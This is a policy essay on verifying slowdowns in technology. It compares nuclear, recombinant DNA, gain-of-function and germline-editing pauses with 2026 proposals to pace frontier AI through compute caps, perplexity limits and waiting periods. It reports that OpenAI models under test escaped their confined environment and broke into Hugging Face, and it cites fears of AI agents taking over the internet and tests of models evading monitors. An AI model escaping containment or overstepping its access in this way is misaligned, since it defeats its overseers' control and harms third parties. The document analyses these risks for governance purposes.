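# Verifying compliance with technology slowdowns: lessons for frontier AI from recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and germline editing

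## What a coordinated slowdown is and what it takes to verify one

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among several developers or states to pause or delay work on a technology, or to limit its pace. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union entered one in 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons. Molecular biologists entered another in 1974, when they put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In September 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies said that their field needed to slow down too.

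Each party to an agreement to slow a technology gives something up and wants to know that the others are doing the same. Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties are keeping the agreement, and judging that evidence in time to respond. Whether the slowdown is wise is a separate question. A company might favor a slowdown and still stay out of it because it can't tell what its competitors are doing.

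### Moratoria, bans, funding pauses and pace limits

A research moratorium suspends an activity until a question is answered or a condition is met. The word comes from debt law. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), written for the US commission then considering human cloning, Robert Cook-Deegan notes that the Oxford English Dictionary gave only one definition, a legal permission for a debtor to postpone payment. His classic example from research is the months in which biologists held off from recombinant DNA experiments while a committee worked out how to do them safely. He contrasts this with "a ban I don't want to call a ban", a prohibition that its backers do not intend to lift but call a moratorium because the word sounds softer and temporary.

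Anyone checking compliance needs to know whether a slowdown is a moratorium or a ban. Parties to a true moratorium expect to resume, so they may reasonably design experiments, train staff and buy equipment in the meantime without violating it. Under a ban, the same preparations look like the start of a violation.

A funding pause binds only the funder. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, or fetal research of more than minimal risk. Lawmakers knew that the work would continue with private money, and it did, in centres funded by clinical fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988, in a passage Cook-Deegan quotes, that the government had lost its most direct line of authority over the field. The government could no longer even monitor the work properly. A funding pause is the easiest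 kind of slowdown to verify, because the funder only has to check its own spending records, but those records are poor evidence of whether the activity has stopped.

A pace limit lets an activity continue but caps how fast it may advance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This is the hardest of the four to check. Finding one forbidden experiment proves that someone broke a moratorium, but finding an AI company training a model reveals little about whether it is complying with a pace limit. To establish a breach, an inspector needs a measure of progress, a baseline and a later reading.

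### The five steps

Verifying a slowdown requires a rule precise enough to tell when someone has broken it, evidence about what the parties are doing, a judgement on that evidence, a response, and an agreed end.

Precise rules are hard to write because drafters have to guess what the technology will look like later. Cook-Deegan's best example concerns mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell that carry a few genes of their own and pass only from mother to child. In 1995 researchers proposed to prevent mitochondrial disease by moving the nucleus of a mother's egg into a donor's egg that had lost its own nucleus. A daughter born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, which makes the procedure an inherited genetic change. But it involves no gene splicing, so it did not automatically fall under the US committee that reviewed gene therapy. In Germany it was very likely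 a crime, and in Britain the licensing authority seemed to have no power to permit it. Even with perfect evidence of what the doctors had done, an observer would have had trouble saying whether they had broken the international consensus against inherited changes. Cook-Deegan suggests having a committee review a broad class of work case by case, so that decisions depend more on the reviewers' judgment than on the wording of the rule.

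Evidence has to come from someone or something able to observe the work, such as a colleague, a supplier, a funder, an inspector or an instrument. Judging that evidence is a separate step, because evidence can mislead. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that a Harvard laboratory had no recombinant DNA agreement on file with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which looked like a violation. Officials froze the laboratory head's recombinant DNA grants for five months before investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules and that the problem was with the paperwork.

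The response has to take away something the violator cares about. Cook-Deegan thinks the recombinant DNA system did this to a physician who broke the rules in 1980, probably for the sake of his reputation, and who mainly lost that reputation as a result. States and rival companies have no grant-giver above them, and often the other parties can respond only by resuming the activity themselves. A breakout is a party's secret or sudden resumption of the restricted activity to gain a decisive lead. The response window runs from when a breakout becomes detectable to when it is too late to answer. Every step before the response, including proof of the violation, has to be finished within that window.

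The agreed condition for ending a slowdown is easy to neglect, as happened twice with American fetal research. A 1974 statute suspended most research on living fetuses until a national commission had made recommendations. The regulations that followed sent in vitro fertilisation and the riskier fetal studies to an Ethics Advisory Board. In 1980 the government let the board lapse but kept the regulation, so researchers needed approval from a body that no longer existed. Congress imposed another moratorium in 1985, pending comment from a new congressional bioethics committee. That committee lost its funding in 1989 without having issued a report, and the moratorium continued until 1993. Nobody had decided on a permanent ban in either case, but the condition for ending the pause had become impossible to meet.

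### How a slowdown erodes

Erosion is the weakening of a slowdown through breaches, exemptions, narrow definitions, activity outside its reach, or lapse. Breaches are the obvious form, but the officials in charge can also grant exemptions. When the US government paused funding for certain virus experiments in 2014, agency heads could let a project continue if they judged it urgent for public health or national security. Narrow definitions leave gaps, as when the US fetal research rules defined a fetus as existing from implantation onward and so arguably left earlier embryos uncovered. Activity outside a slowdown's reach includes the work of private fertility clinics and France's first atomic bomb test, which took place in 1960 while the other three nuclear powers were refraining from tests. A slowdown can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The US ban on funding embryo research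 has been part of annual spending legislation since 1996, so it ends in any year Congress fails to renew it.

Only the breach involves breaking a rule. In the other four situations, the technology can advance while every party complies, so an inspector who looks only for violations could find none even though the slowdown is no longer holding the technology back.

### Five earlier slowdowns

Most of the experience comes from five episodes, four of them in biology. The recombinant DNA episode has two rows in the table below, one for the pause and one for the guidelines that replaced it, because different people monitored compliance in each. Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. In policy, the term mainly refers to experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. Germline editing means changing the DNA of embryos,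 eggs or sperm so that children can inherit the change. An institutional biosafety committee is a research institution's own committee for reviewing its recombinant DNA experiments.

| Slowdown | Parties | Who could observe compliance | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Each side, from a distance, with seismic stations and air sampling | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
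| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists, at the request of a committee of US scientists | Colleagues and competitors | A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, from 1976 | Laboratories with US federal funding; others voluntarily | Institutional biosafety committees and NIH | No end; NIH relaxed them as fears receded |
| H5N1 (bird flu) pause, 2012–13 | About 40 influenza researchers in several countries | The researchers themselves and their funders | The researchers declared it over after a year |
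| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | US agencies and the scientists they fund | The funding agencies | The government replaced it with case-by-case review |
| Restraint on germline editing, since 2015 | Scientists at an international summit; many states through their own laws | Hospitals, ethics committees, colleagues | No agreed end; a scientist in China announced edited babies in 2018 |

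Only the nuclear powers monitored one another as adversaries, using instruments that worked without the other side's consent. The biologists relied for oversight on people who already worked in the field or funded it. This difference is relevant to AI because the parties to a slowdown would include both friendly competitors and hostile states.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers build one with specialised chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. They install tens of thousands or more of these chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy cooling and enough power to supply a town.

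The next step is the training run. In its main stage, pretraining, the system processes a vast quantity of data, mostly by predicting the next fragment of a text, comparing its prediction with the real one, and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Later stages train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used across all these stages. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per fragment of text. By that rule, a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would take about five weeks. A run of this size depends on suppliers of chips and electricity.

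AI progress also depends on researchers, who are less visible than hardware. They look for better methods, mostly through smaller experiments, and a better method produces a stronger model on the same hardware. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical assets are far easier to govern than non-physical ones. By that standard, chips and data centres are promising targets for governance, but ideas are not.

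AI systems now do part of the research as well. This is called recursive self-improvement when the research produces more capable AI systems, and Amodei writes that it has been the main reason for drastically faster progress since about the summer of 2026. It also makes verification harder, because the more of the work AI does, the fewer people know what a company is doing. Human researchers can reveal it when they talk to friends, change employers or quit in protest.

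### The calls of September 2026

An open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their failures. By the summer of 2026 the mood in the industry had changed. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in early June Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development, and that in late July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. OpenAI had also disclosed that models under test had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help pace automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked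 at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" as he left the industry.

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the acceleration and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps. The first is to place embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, inside each AI company. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. He expects the evaluators to make the other two steps verifiable. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did.

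Other AI leaders agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. His post, which *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces in full, contains no rate, date or measure. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also endorsed a slower pace.

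ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists as obstacles domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and the opposition of President Trump, who told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing before release and then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. This comparison makes a speed limit seem somewhat easier to verify than it is, because missiles are physical objects that can be counted.

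On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a milder agreement, a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, and amounts to the companies policing themselves while they press ahead. Basu reports no limit on the pace of development, so auditors can check safety practices but have no slowdown to verify.

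In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation including speed limits and pacing. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The leading proposal for AI is therefore a pace limit, and none of the five earlier episodes was one.

### What a handful of cases can show

The five episodes are a very small sample, and they are not independent, since later biologists knew the recombinant DNA story well and borrowed from it. The table also includes only pauses that began, so it omits the 2023 letter and any other proposed slowdown that failed because the parties did not trust each other enough to start.

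A worse problem is that undetected breaches leave no record. Cook-Deegan writes that no violations of the voluntary recombinant DNA pause "are known to have occurred", and elsewhere he refers to the later breaches "we know about". These qualifications are justified, because the public learned of one of those later breaches from a journalist, months after the event, and new facts about it were still emerging in a patent lawsuit almost twenty years later. If three laboratories had cheated during the pause, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of exposure, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none would have been caught (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

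Even when biologists did comply, verification may have had little to do with it. At first they feared the hazard themselves, and soon they also feared that a scandal would hurt their funding. The pause was also short. Cook-Deegan expects that heavier or less flexible rules would have produced more breaches, because the scientific rewards were large and the danger looked increasingly speculative. AI companies have much more money at stake, and a pace limit might have to last for years.

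Vermeer also concludes that none of his four technologies is a perfect analogue for AI, and that which one fits best depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI requires great resources and physical assets that others can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If it is dangerous and widely accessible, genetic engineering is the closer model. Frontier AI partly fits both cases. Training a model takes an industrial-scale facility, but the finished model is a file, and a thief who copies it needs far less hardware to run it than its developer needed to train it.

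## Defining what is paused: gain-of-function research and the pace of AI

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It was hard to decide which grants the pause covered, even though a funding pause should be easy to verify. Officials, virologists and their critics were still arguing about its scope more than ten years later, after three sets of rules. AI companies that want to limit the pace of their field now have the same problem, because they don't yet agree on what to measure.

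### The funding pause of October 2014

The pause came after a series of safety lapses in the government's own laboratories. It covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The U.S. Government (2014) withheld new funding from projects "reasonably anticipated" to make any of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The government only asked scientists who already had grants, or who had no federal money, to stop voluntarily.

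"Reasonably anticipated" is a test of what a competent scientist would expect, regardless of what the experimenter wants. Even CRS, the research service of the US Congress, missed this when it described the pause as applying where "the intent of the research" was to make a virus more dangerous. A virologist who passes a flu virus from ferret to ferret to learn how it evolves may not want a more transmissible virus, but she could well expect to get one, so the official wording covers her project even though a test of intent would not.

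The wording also gave no baseline for "enhanced", and a modified virus can be more dangerous than one parent strain and less dangerous than the other. It set no minimum size for the change. It also didn't define "SARS viruses", which left room for argument over whether it covered the many bat coronaviruses related to SARS.

NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) describes how NIH classified projects. Scientists could still apply for funding for any project. Reviewers who noticed possible gain-of-function work recorded it in an administrative note, which did not affect the application's score. A program official, the NIH employee who manages a grant, then decided whether the work met the definition. If it did, the official could ask the scientist to redirect the money to experiments outside the pause. NIH also withheld continuation funding from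 projects that met the definition, and dealt with ongoing grants case by case.

So the person who classified a project also managed it, and relied largely on the applicant's account of what the experiment might produce. Redirection makes sense if the aim is to stop only the dangerous step, but applicants also learn from it where the boundary lies. The best-known dispute over such a classification concerns a US grant that passed money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

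According to Francis Collins, then director of NIH, the pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half of the paused projects resumed while the pause was still in force. Officials may have granted exceptions too easily, or the definition may have covered work that nobody had meant to stop.

Virologists took the second view, and MERS research was a good example of their concern. Ordinary mice don't get the disease, so Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina had been adapting the virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. A virus that newly sickens mice is more harmful to mammals, so the definition covered the work, although a virus adapted to mice need not be more dangerous to people. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that many researchers were unsure how to proceed.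 It also quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, who called the pause "really excellent news".

The government specified that the pause would end when it adopted a new policy. It allowed six months for advisers to deliberate and three more to write the policy, but the process took more than three years, ending on 19 December 2017.

### The rules that followed

Each later rule changed both the scope and the person who first applied it.

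| Rule | What it covers | Test | Who classifies first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | "Reasonably anticipated" to become more harmful or transmissible in mammals | NIH program officials |
| Review framework, December 2017 | Pathogens enhanced until they could probably cause a pandemic | "Reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use one | The funding agency |
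| Policy of May 2024 | A long list of dangerous agents, and any pathogen enhanced to pandemic potential | "Reasonably anticipated" to have one of the listed outcomes | The scientist, then the institution |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease | Seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, with possibly significant consequences for society | Grant holders, then NIH |

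Under the 2017 framework, a committee of the US health department reviewed the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. The committee had reviewed only three projects by January 2023, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the system. The number was small partly because the framework covered only pathogens likely both to spread widely among people and to make them seriously ill. It also excluded vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses, and the committee saw only the proposals that the funding agency chose to refer. The auditors complained that the framework gave agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that had caused trouble in 2014.

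The committee reviewed only three projects, perhaps because very few scientists proposed work of this kind, or perhaps because the agency screened out projects it should have referred. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to reclassify a sample of the projects the agency did not refer.

Critics of the research thought that scientists and their funders could avoid the rule by classifying their work as outside it. An experiment at Boston University in 2022 showed how easily people could disagree in good faith about what counts as gain-of-function research. Scientists there combined the original strain of the Covid-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of infected mice, while the original strain killed all of them and Omicron killed none. The university denied that this was gain-of-function research because the hybrid was less deadly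 than the original strain, but it was far deadlier than Omicron. The university's biosafety committee had approved the work, but officials at NIH's infectious disease institute, which had supported the laboratory, said that they would have wanted to discuss it beforehand.

In early 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended a wider definition without the blanket exclusions for vaccines and surveillance. The May 2024 policy widened the scope and made self-classification official. The scientist assesses the project first, a review body at the institution checks the assessment, and the funder checks it again. These decisions are at least visible, and an auditor can reopen any of them.

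The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order covers research that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as a change in the range of animals an agent can infect. The definition therefore depends on both intent and results, and a scientist can't know the results before doing the experiment. NIH told grant holders to search their portfolios for such work, and that summer it suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause had not affected. The 120 days ended in September 2025 without a new policy.

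### A cap on training compute

Applying a cap on training compute requires only comparing a model's total with the cap, not forecasting the result of an experiment. Developers hold the logs, and outsiders can make a rough check by counting chips. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take almost five months to reach it.

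This measure becomes less reliable as methods improve. In early December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that outsiders had assumed much more. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes training after pretraining and calls it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter replies that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a 10²⁶ cap would have allowed some models that advanced the frontier.

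Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls this improvement software efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁶ operations today would fit under a 10²⁶ cap in two years. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would need to know how fast methods were improving, and companies guard that information closely.

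A developer could also comply with the wording of the cap while evading its purpose. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating those attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question, so the developer could record it as ordinary use. The developer could also have an older model write training data for a new one and leave the older model's operations out of the total. A workable cap needs rules covering both practices.

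### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. After pretraining, the company tests a model on text it has not seen. For each fragment, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithm of these probabilities:

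loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model always gave the correct fragment a probability of 0.4, its loss in natural logarithms would be about 0.92 and its perplexity 2.5. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely fragments. A lower loss means better predictions, so a limit on capability is set as a minimum allowed loss.

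overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay above each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with a wider call for companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

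*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists and answers four problems that Pachocki concedes: scores are hard to compare across companies, they aren't directly linked to tests of what a model can do, they don't reflect any progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen and his colleagues think a reasonable third party could solve the first problem fairly easily with a shared set of test data, and they worry more about cheating.

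A company under this limit would want its model to look worse than it is. The crudest trick Larsen and colleagues describe is to build a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite even though it remains extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once. A change in how the company cuts text into fragments is harder to judge. If a model's negative logarithms over a passage of 25 fragments add up to 20, the loss is 0.80. If the company cuts the same passage into 20 longer fragments and the total stays the same, the loss rises to 1.00, though the model predicts the passage just as well. Averaging over characters instead of fragments would remove this particular distortion.

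Other changes can't be remedied this way, because a company might have honest reasons to train on unusual data or for an objective other than predicting the next fragment. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would depend either on good faith or on technically skilled auditors who read the training code and data and try to draw out hidden abilities, but Pachocki doesn't say who would do this.

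### What perplexity misses

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which he compares with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. Faisal gives the numbers:

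| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points in capability score but hardly at all in loss. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cautions that the companies measured loss on different data and that the capability scores came from different test set-ups. These caveats matter little when comparing models from a single company.

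Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted most of this progress.

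METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Measures of capability have not sped up to match. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of test data is small. A limit on loss would be more restrictive now than it would have been in 2024, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much capability it would hold back.

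Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* comes closest to estimating how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability rose 52 per cent as fast when the underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that carried over to the leading companies, a year under a perplexity limit would still bring about six months' worth of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would. A company that could advance only through training after pretraining would put more effort into it, which would weaken the limit further.

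That shift of effort might be dangerous in itself. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) picks out two of Anthropic's objections: companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning further, even though it makes models' aims harder to keep in line with their developers', and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the second effect an overhang, a store of discovered but unused progress. A company that broke the agreement or reached its end could use it all at once, and a thief could take it to a competitor. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods. Even without such a limit, they favour OpenAI's proposal, because some delay is better than none and because companies could amend a standard once they had one.

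### A waiting period for new models

The third yardstick is a delay. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable AI. For legislation, he proposed 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own delay could also grow.

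Checking compliance with this rule requires a date and a record of what people and programs did with the model. Anthropic keeps those records, and an embedded evaluator could inspect them. In effect, the rule limits a company's AI research to tools at least 14 days old. Human researchers continue their work and the company keeps using the previous model, so it loses only the new model's advantage over the old one for two weeks.

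Häggström (2026) quotes both versions of the rule in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and their wording differs. Anthropic's promise covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", while its proposal for legislation says that a new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities" of future ones. The promise sets a test of intent, like the one CRS wrongly read into the 2014 pause, whereas the legislative version covers the use itself. If engineers asked the new model to fix a fault in their data-processing software, and the repair also sped up the next training run, the promise would arguably allow this but the legislative version probably wouldn't.

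The start of the clock is also hard to define. Developers train models in stages and can use unfinished versions, so a company could use a nearly complete model for weeks of research before declaring its training over. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier, and the answer depends on the measure used. o3 clearly advanced it by capability score but not by loss, while GPT-4.5 did advance it by loss.

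Anthropic took two other steps at about the same time. It delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to Faisal. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. The release pause is by far the easiest step to verify, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but it has little to do with how fast the company's research goes. The lowest point on Anthropic's published loss curve is a system that the company uses internally and has not released.

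### Who decides what counts as AI research

All three yardsticks leave some activity outside the limit, and a company can gain by moving work there. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, which requires a rule for classifying every large computing job. The rule should still work when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

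Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject that only because they want companies to keep spending on safety research and serving customers. Each exclusion creates an incentive to label work as exempt, much as the 2017 framework's exclusion for vaccine development did. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count some harmless work as capabilities work rather than exempt harmful work, they treat jobs that use little compute as negligible, and they suggest dropping the narrower exclusions if these prove too hard to judge. The 2014 pause had no such rule of thumb for doubtful cases, and each program official had to settle them alone.

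Ignoring small computing jobs is risky, because small experiments may produce a better training method. However, it makes an inspector's work manageable. An inspector can ask for the month's hundred largest jobs and their stated purposes, but can't follow every idea a researcher tries on a few chips.

Kaplan would classify work by its results rather than by the type of activity. He proposes three measures instead of a single limit: a score for what the finished model can do, tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would verify these measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first attempt at estimating this speedup, along with figures on how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

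A results-based rule is harder to evade by relabelling, but the results are getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report this difficulty with the abilities most useful for AI research. Their organisation, METR, also tried to assess from inside Anthropic how far AI was accelerating research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence behind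 them.

### Too weak, or a mistake

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is too short and that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI beyond anyone's control, and that no progress happens during each wait. The total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same generous assumptions, the 60 to 90 days proposed for legislation would add up to a delay of 360 to 540 days. Since the older model keeps working during the wait, the real delay would be shorter in both cases, perhaps much shorter.

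His arithmetic is a good argument against setting the waiting period at 14 days but a weaker one against having a waiting period, because a company that already has the records and audits in place can extend it to 60 days without setting up anything new. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step. Larger steps may not follow, and Häggström notes that Anthropic won't take them without guarantees about its competitors.

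Others think any slowdown is a mistake. One argument, which President Trump made in September, is that rivals would gain ground. Amodei himself rejects a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. A company several months ahead of any competitor outside the agreement can wait 14 days at little risk. If it had to wait 90 days for every new model, it might soon lose its lead.

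A second argument is that people will die because of the delay. Amodei, who began as a biologist, expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, and each month of slower progress delays them. The US government accepted a similar point about viruses in 2014, when it listed earlier warning of natural pandemics and new medical products among the presumed benefits of the research it was pausing. How much benefit is lost depends heavily on how the pause is defined. A limit that exempts medical uses of existing models sacrifices much less than one that covers everything an AI company does, but it also gives the company more ways to continue its research outside the limit.

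The third argument is that slowing down could increase the danger, through heavier reinforcement learning or the sudden use of stored-up methods. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. They add that the burst need not happen if developers lift the limits gradually or never. Their reply assumes someone can see the store of unused methods growing, but none of the three yardsticks measures it.

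## Peers watching one another: the recombinant DNA and H5N1 pauses

Molecular biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and flu researchers paused some H5N1 experiments in 2012. Neither group appointed anyone to check compliance, and no breach of either pause has come to light. Most of these scientists had good reasons to keep their word and some chance of noticing if a colleague didn't. But they could see much less of one another's work than people usually assume.

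### From one laboratory to the Berg letter

The first pause involved a single laboratory. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described her plan on a summer course, her instructor was alarmed and telephoned Berg, who consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a meeting a year later at which Mertz said she had made the joined DNA, and someone in the audience asked whether she had put it into *E. coli*. The only verification was her answer that she had destroyed it in an autoclave, a steam steriliser.

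Berg's laboratory lost its lead by holding back. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco went ahead with bacterial DNA, which worried people less than a tumour virus did. Boyer supplied EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves ends that can stick together again, and Cohen supplied pSC101, a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium). By March 1973 they could splice a gene into a plasmid and have bacteria copy it.

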